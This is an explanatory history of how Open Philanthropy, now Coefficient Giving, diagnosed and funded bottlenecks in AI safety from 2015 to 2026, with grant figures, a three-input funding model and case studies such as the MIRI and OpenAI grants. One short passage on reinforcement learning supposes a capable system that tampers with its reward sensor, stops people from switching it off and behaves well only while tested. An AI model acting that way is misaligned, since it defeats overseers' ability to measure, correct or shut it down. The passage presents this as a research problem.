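# How Open Philanthropy Diagnosed and Funded the Constraints on AI Safety, 2015–2026

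## The funder and what a bottleneck is

Open Philanthropy, known since November 2025 as Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropic funder and adviser with offices in San Francisco and Washington. Its staff recommend grants in fields including malaria, housing policy and farm animal welfare. In 2015 it began to support AI safety, the research, policy work and training that aim to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It has been the field's largest philanthropic funder for most of the years since. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana.

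A funder in that position has to judge what the field lacks most at a given moment and spend accordingly, as well as pick the best applications. Its staff usually call this lack a "bottleneck", a term that has a fairly exact meaning but is easy to use loosely.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

When Tuna and Moskovitz were setting up Good Ventures in 2011, they had not decided where to give. Most people told them to follow their passions, which Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* was not much help. They turned to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. The foundation and GiveWell created GiveWell Labs, a research project free to look at any cause, instead of hiring staff for Good Ventures, which still has none. According to Coefficient Giving's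 *Our History*, the Labs staff looked for important problems that other donors neglected and that money could help solve. By 2013 they were exploring global catastrophic risks, a category that came to include AI.

In 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. GiveWell wanted a name that did not belong to one partner alone, and already saw that the two projects might end up in separate organisations. They separated on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that most staff by then worked on only one of the two projects, which used different criteria, and that Open Philanthropy's more debatable bets could hurt GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The new organisation became a limited liability company. It lost the tax deduction on its running expenses as a result, but its staff were free to spend time on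 investments, lobbying groups and other recipients that are awkward for a private foundation to support. Some ties remain, as GiveWell (2017) lists Tuna on its own board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's.

The company directs money that belongs to others. Karnofsky wrote at the split that it would "employ staff, not make grants directly", and Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes much the same arrangement today. A staff member, the grant investigator, finds a possible grantee or picks up an application and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the details, longer for complicated grants, and then asks for conditional approval. After that approval, the company formally recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another paying body, which runs legal checks and sends the money. More than 99.5% of conditionally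 approved grants have gone through.

The body that pays for a grant almost never overturns it at the last step. The donors exert influence earlier, by deciding which kinds of work they will support and how fast they want to spend. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), staff acknowledged that Good Ventures passes over some opportunities that the staff themselves rate as outstanding, such as conservative groups working on AI policy.

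Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, after other donors had begun to provide more of the money it directed. For most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). According to chief executive Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), other donors provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. That was over $100 million (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported over $200 million from other donors the following year, out of more than $1 billion across all causes. With the new name, the old programmes became funds that any large donor can join. Each fund now has its own list of grants, replacing a single central database, so totalling the grants requires combining the lists.

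### The teams that handle AI

Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, divide the AI work by purpose: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity of people and institutions to respond. The organisation's teams are not divided by these purposes.

The Technical AI Safety team funds research on the AI systems themselves, such as tests for dangerous abilities and methods for keeping a model under control. Peter Favaloro took over the team in late 2024. A year later it had just three grantmakers, according to a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. The AI Governance & Policy team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, supports work on laws, company practices and international arrangements. It directed over $140 million in 2025,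 according to Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). A capacity-building team funds ways to bring people into both AI safety and biosecurity, such as courses, fellowships and career advice.

There are also two newer teams. Claire Zabel launched one in 2025 for projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The other team works on American AI policy under Caleb Watney, and Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised it in mid-2026.

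### How much money, and why the counts disagree

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update, gives the organisation's own annual totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Field-building here means funding people, institutions and training rather than a particular research result. The table shows these totals alongside an outside analyst's count in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which is based on the public grants database.

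| Year | Coefficient Giving's own total | Outside count from public grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | $46M |
| 2024 | $168M | $63.6M |
| 2025 | $351M | not given |
| 2026 | over $1B (expected) | not given |

The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Some commitments run for several years, so grantees will spend part of the 2026 total in 2027 and later. The update mentions more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

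The two counts for 2024 differ by more than $100 million, and much of the difference probably comes from how the organisation labelled its grants. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, another outside analysis, counted only grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Capacity building had its own label, so such a count can miss a fellowship for AI safety researchers. The same analysis projected $105 million for 2025 by extending a straight line through past years, which was less than a third of what the organisation later reported. The projection was too low partly because of the narrow label and partly because giving grew suddenly.

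The public record is also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* allows staff to leave a grant unpublished if publicity would endanger the grantee or undermine the work. Entries usually appear some months after the grant, and one entry may cover several similar grants. The old database also generally left out money from other donors. If their share of AI funding was near the 15% that Berger reported for all causes, it would account for at most about $25 million of the 2024 gap.

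Even the organisation's own figures need care. Berger put its 2024 grants for technical safety research at roughly $50 million, while the figure in the team's job advertisement was $40 million. More importantly, the $351 million for 2025 seems to leave out much of the governance work, since the update does not name policy among the things it covers. In *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, Coefficient Giving expected the whole catastrophic-risk division to move over $500 million in 2025. AI at $351 million and biosecurity at $65 million make only $416 million, but adding the governance team's $140 million brings the sum to $556 million, which fits the forecast. This is an inference from a forecast, but anyone who compares the $351 million with another funder's total should allow for this possible omission.

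### A model with three inputs

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose increase would raise the field's output most at present, while more of the others would add little. For a funder, the relevant inputs are money, teams worth funding, and the time of the grantmakers who decide between them. In the simplest model a project needs all three in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one sets the total:

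*projects funded = min(M / c, T, k × G)*

Here *M* is the money available, *c* is the cost of a project, *T* is the number of fundable teams, *G* is the number of grantmakers, and *k* is the number of projects each grantmaker can investigate in a year.

In a hypothetical example, a funder has $100 million and each project costs $1 million, so the money would cover 100 projects. There are 60 fundable teams, but the funder's three grantmakers can each investigate only 10 projects a year. The funder therefore supports 30 projects and leaves $70 million unspent. Another $50 million or 20 more good teams would not increase the number of projects funded, but a fourth grantmaker would add 10.

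A fifth and a sixth grantmaker add 10 projects each, which brings the total to 60, but a seventh would have no teams left to investigate. The bottleneck has moved from grantmakers to teams, so the funder would now do better to spend on a training programme or a search for founders. Money becomes the limit only once the funder has more than ten grantmakers and more than 100 fundable teams.

How much a funder gains by easing a bottleneck depends on how soon it reaches the next limit. If there were only 35 fundable teams, grantmaker time would still be the bottleneck at first, but the fourth grantmaker would add 5 projects and the fifth none. Open Philanthropy's technical safety work seems to have been in a similar position around 2024. In a forum comment, Favaloro agreed that too little grantmaking capacity had held the work back, but added that when his colleagues looked for the opportunities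 they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A funder that considers only the shortage of grantmakers may hire people who then have too few projects to fund.

### When one input can stand in for another

Grant sizes vary in practice. A grantmaker short of time can give each project more money, because a $3 million grant does not take three times as long to investigate as a $1 million one. The funder in the example could give all $100 million to the same 30 projects, at about $3.3 million each.

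The value of the extra money depends on how quickly returns fall within a project. Suppose, again for illustration, that a project's output grows with the square root of its budget, so that $4 million buys twice the output of $1 million. The 30 enlarged projects then produce as much as about 55 of the original size. A fourth grantmaker would let the funder spread the same money over 40 projects, raising output to about 63. If the funder instead kept the old staff and added $10 million, output would rise to only about 57. Both inputs now help, but the funder would need $33 million in extra money to match the effect of one more grantmaker. Staff time is therefore still the bottleneck under the definition, though less absolutely than before.

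Coefficient Giving has been making this substitution. Most of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic-risk teams have ever made date from 2026, and the organisation has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can complete more. The amount one grantmaker can move is therefore not fixed. In its spring 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving said that its grantmakers move an average of more than $10 million a year each, and that many move more than $50 million in their first year.

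Other choices use more staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, distinguishes opportunistic grantmaking, which responds to applications, from active grantmaking, in which staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit someone to run it. Active grantmaking takes far more hours per dollar. As the AI teams shifted toward it, the same number of people could move less money, so the funder's own choice helped worsen the shortage of grantmakers. That may well have been the right choice, but the simple model can't be used to judge it, because it counts projects without measuring their quality. For the same reason, hasty investigations appear in the model to have only benefits.

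### Constrained for whom, and when

Whether AI safety is "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained" depends on how much one more unit of each input would add for a particular funder at a particular time, though people in the field often use these labels as if they were permanent. A field can have far too few researchers in total and still be funding-constrained, if good researchers are waiting for grants.

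In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff argued that AI safety remained underfunded and needed more donors. By the following spring, it was saying in a hiring notice that the biggest constraint was people, not funding. These statements can both be true because Good Ventures had more money than the staff could place well, while certain grantees needed money from other donors. A policy group on the American right gains from having donors on the right, a group working in Europe gains from European donors, and many grantees want no single source to supply most of their budget. For reasons like these, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants.

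EA Funds, which runs several smaller grantmaking funds, saw a different shortage in 2026. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it bet that a great deal of philanthropic money was about to arrive and that the field had too few organisations to absorb it. In the model's terms, EA Funds was worried about *T*, while Coefficient Giving was worried about *G*. The word "talent" is unreliable because it covers both, and a shortage of people who can run a research group calls for quite different grants from a shortage of people who can assess one.

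The model assumes a fixed number of teams, which is reasonable over one year but wrong over ten. A commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* argued that if very few people can contribute usefully, the answer is to spend more on finding and training such people, and that the programmes doing this may also be short of money. A shortage of talent this year can result from a shortage of training grants some years earlier. Having enough money for every good team is therefore no reason for a funder with a long horizon to stop spending.

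### What would count as evidence

Unfilled posts are the clearest sign that people are scarce. Staff at Coefficient Giving report that they routinely close hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and Berger described a failed search in 2024 for a senior outsider to lead technical safety grantmaking. But an unfilled post shows a shortage only relative to the employer's pay, location and standard. One commenter on the May 2026 recruiting post complained about the standard, having heard that successful candidates needed about six years of experience, and wondered why the appeals for applicants did not mention it. A Coefficient Giving team leader answered that generalist posts often suit new graduates, but that the organisation can take on only so many before it runs out of experienced managers. If that is right, grantmakers are scarce partly because there are too few people to supervise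 them.

Unspent budgets also suggest a shortage of grantmakers. According to the recruiting post, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions unspent for another year. But money can go unspent for other reasons, such as when the funder doubts the projects on offer or expects better ones later. Berger thought the roughly $50 million for technical safety research in 2024 was too little, and blamed both hiring difficulties and disappointment with the returns on earlier grants. Hiring more grantmakers would not have solved the second problem unless they had also changed the funder's judgement of the quality of the work.

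Good applicants turned away are the most ambiguous sign, because the cause may be a shortage of either money or staff. If the funder has assessed them and wants to support them but cannot pay, money is short. If nobody had time to read the proposal properly, staff are short. The technical safety team's advertisement of late 2025 described the second situation, with three grantmakers who had to triage promising proposals aggressively. Visible funding gaps at well-regarded organisations are no easier to interpret. The same commenter named five groups that could, he thought, each use another $10 million, and asked why those gaps existed if money was available. The team leader replied that a grantee may be looking for other donors on purpose, or its next million may fall below the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. Its need may also have arisen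 since the last investigation, or its renewal may be waiting in a queue. Only the last two explanations indicate too little staff time.

Much of this testimony comes from job advertisements and recruiting posts, which are written to persuade people that their applications would matter. The writers are probably sincere, and they know things about unspent money and unread proposals that outsiders cannot. But they would be unlikely to say in a recruiting post that more applicants would make little difference.

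Better evidence of a bottleneck comes from changing one input and seeing how the output changes. The technical safety team is a rough example. It made $40 million in grants in 2024. After Favaloro hired more grantmakers and opened a public call for proposals, the team expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. We would expect such an increase if grantmaker time had been the bottleneck. But over the same period, leadership also became more optimistic about technical research, and more capable AI models gave researchers more to study, so the new staff cannot account for the whole increase.

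## Starting a field with few people and few projects to fund

In 2015 Open Philanthropy had plenty of money for AI safety but very few projects to fund. Only a few organisations worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and most had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, mostly worked on other problems, so a funder that wanted to support AI safety on a large scale first had to help create the field.

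### The diagnosis of 2016

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, made AI one of its main priorities in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability (roughly, how much a funder can hope to achieve). He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried that someone might use it to seize power or cause enormous damage, or that a capable system might pursue a goal its designers had not intended.

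Universities and companies were spending heavily on AI research, but machine-learning researchers had little professional reason to think about catastrophic risk, and the people who worked on that risk generally had little experience of mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky wanted top researchers to take a leading role in work on catastrophic risk, and institutions with policy expertise to work out what governments and companies should do in different scenarios.

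The gap left Open Philanthropy with few "shovel-ready" grants, Karnofsky's term for grants that staff could investigate and recommend quickly. A few existing organisations could use more money. To fund anything else, staff would have to find researchers, agree with them on which problems mattered and often help design the project. Staff time was already scarcer than money across the organisation. In the three-input model, there were few fundable teams (*T*), and each grantmaker could handle few projects a year (*k*).

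Karnofsky normally preferred causes with many grants ready to make and modest demands on staff. AI had few such grants and needed a lot of staff time, but he chose it because he thought the possible stakes were far higher than in any other cause he had examined. Fields take a long time to grow, so he regarded even a 20-year horizon as urgent for a philanthropist. Senior staff who spent 2016 learning the subject and meeting researchers would also be better placed to find good grants later. He was using staff time, the scarcest input, to increase the number of future projects, and he promised to review that decision after about a year.

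### Why more people seemed useful even if the first research failed

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt. He had put weight on the argument that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that technical work done at the time would be irrelevant. The argument weakened once he focused on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, because methods would have less time to change. Researchers had also shown him problems they could start on immediately.

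One such problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays a video game can raise its reward only by scoring more points. A far more capable system, acting in the real world, might tamper with the sensor that measures its reward and then stop people from switching it off. It might behave well in every test and do this only after release. Researchers could already look for designs that avoid the problem.

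Karnofsky thought this research would be worth funding even if none of the early results proved useful, because it would increase the number of technically skilled people who had thought hard about the risks. These people would be available later, when the problems were clearer. He added that the people he funded should still be doing good and plausibly useful work, partly because it is hard to draw researchers into a field without concrete problems.

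The argument is sensible, but if disappointing research doesn't count against the programme, failure is difficult to recognise without some other measure. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of the AI grants, proposed measuring the growth of the field. He reasoned that nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term course of civilisation, but a funder can at least track which grants bring people in. However, a growing headcount is weak evidence of progress if the newcomers work on the wrong problems.

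Karnofsky also tested his plans on outsiders. Open Philanthropy requested conversations with 35 AI researchers whom its staff did not already know well, and tried especially hard to reach sceptics. It had held 25 conversations by the time he wrote, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected and became slightly more positive about the cause. The researchers were generally supportive, but most had spent little time on the question, so their support was not an informed endorsement. A few prominent people whom he suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk, so the sample was probably more supportive than the field as a whole.

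His published reservations covered most of the objections that critics later made. He wrote that his estimate of the 20-year probability could be wrong, and that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber" that exaggerated the importance of the cause. He also wrote that more attention to AI risk could produce alarmist press coverage, which could lead to premature regulation and turn researchers against the subject. AI companies might do all the necessary work without philanthropic help. Catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, or the future might be too uncertain to plan for.

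### Buying expert judgement with a shared call for proposals

Five early grants show how Open Philanthropy tried to ease different shortages.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for a call for proposals | $1,186,000 | Academics working on safety, and experts to choose between them |
| August 2016 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $500,000 for one year | Full-time safety researchers |
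| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years | A base for safety research in a leading university |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Influence and contacts at a leading AI laboratory |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years | Informed advice for policymakers |

The first of these came before Karnofsky published his diagnosis. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit run by volunteers, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Afterwards, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million. It invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of this, and nearly 300 did. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), this was the first call for proposals explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff followed the applications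 closely, decided that good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000 (also recorded in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*). The call funded 37 projects.

A panel of experts chose the projects. Karnofsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined if its own non-technical staff had been choosing them. The AI researcher Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, sat on the panel and argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected in the first round. Ten advanced, and four of those eventually received money.

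The institute had to distribute Musk's donation evenly over three years, so it could not spend all of it if it accepted any one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's contribution removed that constraint, and Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before the extra money arrived. Six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The grant may have added fewer than eight projects, since the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time. Karnofsky considered time scarcer than money, so Lempel's doubt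 about his time matters more than his approval of the spending.

The call also could have done more to attract mainstream researchers. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. GiveWell's staff suspected that the small budgets and long application put people off and contributed to the shortage of projects on deep learning, the method that now underlies the leading AI systems.

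By 2017 the staff had also become more worried that academics would call their existing research safety work and carry on as before. Expert reviewers can more easily judge whether a proposal is good computer science than whether the applicant would have done the work anyway.

### A university centre

A small project grant gives a professor little reason to change direction compared with a new centre. In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy to start work at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the centre. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

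A centre of this kind could bring together the two groups that Karnofsky had found far apart. Students could learn about safety without leaving a respected computer science department, and established researchers could spend more time on it. Staff had also studied philanthropists' earlier attempts to build fields and found that the successful ones very often included new academic centres.

The grant probably made a large difference to whether the centre opened. Russell already had some research money, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new support. He thought it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's contribution averaged $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need other donors to spend that much.

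Staff recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Few other early grants came with such a definite test. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now lists at $11,955,246. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but not whether the forecast came true.

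Dewey extended the academic programme with workshops, a large grant to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, and small planning grants that gave professors and staff time to discuss possible research. He was also preparing a fellowship for doctoral students. He dealt with academics personally because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain in writing. He reported that researchers were easier to interest than he had expected, but with this approach each grant took a lot of staff time.

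### An organisation that few people could judge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the clearest example of an organisation ready to take money. It had existed since 2000 and was among the first to write in detail about how to give an AI system the right goals. Its main research programme, Agent Foundations, was highly mathematical. Much of it concerned how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The work did not fit any established academic specialty, so few people were clearly qualified to assess it.

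Open Philanthropy put unusual effort into evaluating MIRI's research. It asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review five recent results that MIRI had chosen. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions. Most of the reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the combined output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

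Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they might have misjudged the research, and valued having some people in the field who took a different approach. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

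MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, even if the work had made real progress, unless they had much longer to discuss it. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence of the research's quality. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged the prediction but saw no better way to get an outside opinion.

The judgement changed soon after a machine-learning researcher of very high standing wrote a strongly positive review of MIRI's result on "logical induction", a method for assigning those probabilities. Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it had made other grants in the field by then, so a larger sum for MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement. The review also helped to secure the grant,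 because so few people could assess the work that one more expert could have a great deal of influence.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, four times the combined size of the three earlier grants in the table. OpenAI was then a non-profit less than two years old, and most of its work aimed to make AI more capable. It had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership in response (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

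Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from working with the lab, rather than from the research the money would fund. Its staff believed that their work on AI would matter most if transformative AI came early. In that case, a leading AI lab would probably have far more influence than any organisation devoted only to safety. Its advisers judged that only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were clearly in that position. A funder with a role inside such a lab could respond to events without having to predict them. The partnership might also introduce Open Philanthropy's staff to leading researchers, make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it.

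The OpenAI grant suited a funder with more money than projects, because OpenAI could use $10 million a year. But it also committed Karnofsky's time, which he had identified as scarcer than money.

The grant to OpenAI involved close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Amodei and another technical adviser, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Staff had consulted other laboratories and safety organisations, but they had relied heavily on their technical advisers, including these two, to decide which laboratories mattered. This reliance was an example of the echo-chamber risk that Karnofsky had written about the year before.

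Critics responded within weeks. OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, so some observers thought $30 million was cheap for a board seat. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that the low price was a warning. He reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting the approval of a funder known for its concern about safety. He thought future donors and researchers would treat the grant as an endorsement.

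Commenters replied that Hoffman had no evidence that OpenAI needed such approval, since it already had famous founders and could hire whom it liked. They also pointed out that a pledge is not the same as money received. OpenAI's accounts support this point. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million and the grant would have covered nearly a third. But if the money did matter, Hoffman's other objection was that Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the risk.

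How much the grant expanded OpenAI depends on what would have happened without it. In a later online discussion, someone who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky thought there was almost no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019, or that its first donors would have given more. Another participant objected that such research is unpredictable, and that extra money allows more attempts at a breakthrough before funds run out. Both could be right, in which case the grant sped OpenAI up somewhat but did not determine whether it survived.

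The influence Open Philanthropy bought is even harder to measure. The same person said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the board's agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that there were legal limits on what anyone could disclose. OpenAI produced important safety research in these years. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on training models with human feedback. However, he was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, so his work there is weak evidence of what the grant achieved.

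Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found the rival lab Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year, but Open Philanthropy no longer had a seat of its own. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Toner said the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. Altman returned within days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director with ties to effective altruism, lost their seats.

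Some critics now treat that outcome as proof that the grant was a mistake from the start. They add that the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there, some of them on making AI more capable. Defenders reply that the dismissal might well have held, and that the critics would then have judged the board's influence very differently. This is a fair warning against judging a risky grant only by its outcome, but it doesn't answer an objection that anyone could have made in 2017. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by OpenAI's likely importance when transformative AI arrived, perhaps many years later, yet the money secured a formal role for only a few years. If access then was the main benefit, the funder needed a way to keep the seat or a good reason to think its influence would last without it.

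Open Philanthropy had planned to review the partnership each year, and more thoroughly after three years, asking whether it had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. The public record only partly answers that question. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded before the events of 2023, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He also thought that OpenAI had done several good things and set important precedents. He described his job as finding ten things to do and having nine "fail embarrassingly" because the tenth might make up for them.

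That approach, which Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, can justify a grant that had a poor chance of success. The justification is weaker when a failed grant could do harm as well as waste money, and that possibility is a large part of the case against this grant. Cari Tuna told Forbes India in 2025 that she and Moskovitz had backed the AI laboratories before it was obvious that the laboratories would make money, and that neither they nor their foundation owned a stake in OpenAI. Her statement answers the suspicion that they stood to profit, but it doesn't settle whether they increased the risk.

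### What should AI policy aim for?

By 2017 Dewey knew where to look for technical safety researchers, because machine-learning departments already contained people with the right skills. He had no comparable source of people for what he called AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI. This work required knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and AI, which no academic discipline combined. He told his audience that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" and was making small experimental grants to see who would be productive.

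A much larger experiment followed in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence community's research agency, led the centre, which Georgetown called the largest in the United States devoted to AI and policy. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials often equated safety with technological superiority. It warned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could increase the risk of accidents and arms races, so officials needed better advice before calls for government action became frequent.

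Open Philanthropy funded CSET to give policy advice without deciding which policies it should recommend. This suited Open Philanthropy's uncertainty, but staff still worried that the centre might draw attention to AI and so bring about premature regulation. They also relied heavily on Matheny and said they would have to reconsider their support if he left. CSET received money from other donors, including $2 million for work on AI and cybersecurity from the Hewlett Foundation's November 2019 grant, *Georgetown University*, but Open Philanthropy remained a much larger donor. It added $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92 million that August, which brought Open Philanthropy's total commitment to about $102 million.

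Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, explained the reasoning behind such grants in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). He used the term "intermediate goals" for things a funder might try to bring about now because they should make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. One candidate is tighter regulation in America and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Another is faster AI progress, which might make politics more cooperative through economic growth but would leave less time to develop safeguards.

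Funders are usually unsure whether they can achieve a goal. With AI, Muehlhauser was also unsure whether achieving it would do good or harm, which he called "sign uncertainty". He didn't directly compare AI with other fields, but his opening example, from nuclear security, shows the difference. When the Soviet Union was collapsing, two foundations paid for work that helped persuade Congress to fund the securing and dismantling of Soviet weapons. The programme eventually eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Its backers could not be sure it would succeed, but few people would have doubted that unsecured nuclear weapons were dangerous.

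### The cost of not knowing the sign

Muehlhauser gave an example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

*0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,*

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose, to extend his example, that the chance of having an effect is still 40% but the effect may be harmful. The grant has a 25% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

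*0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 10 units.*

Each unit now costs $100,000. The grant has lost three-quarters of its value, even though its goal is still more likely to help than to harm. A funder that requires at least one unit for every $50,000 would accept the first grant and reject the second. If benefit and harm were equally likely, the grant would be worth nothing on average, however capable its recipients were.

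Research can recover some of this value. Suppose a $200,000 study would establish whether the goal is good or bad before the funder commits the $1 million. The goal has a five-in-eight chance of being good, because 25 is five-eighths of 40. The funder always pays for the study but makes the larger grant only if the result is favourable. On average, it spends $825,000 and gains 25 units, or one unit for every $33,000, so the study and grant together pass the test that the grant alone failed.

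But this assumes that the study gives a clear answer. If the study might be inconclusive, and the funder would then make no grant, it needs about a one-in-three chance of settling the question to meet the same standard. So research into what to aim for is valuable only if researchers have a reasonable chance of finding the answer.

Muehlhauser's programme supported such research, including work at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey had earlier recommended $100,000 over two years for AI Impacts, a small group working on strategic questions. Muehlhauser also backed the few goals he had come to think were clearly good, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.

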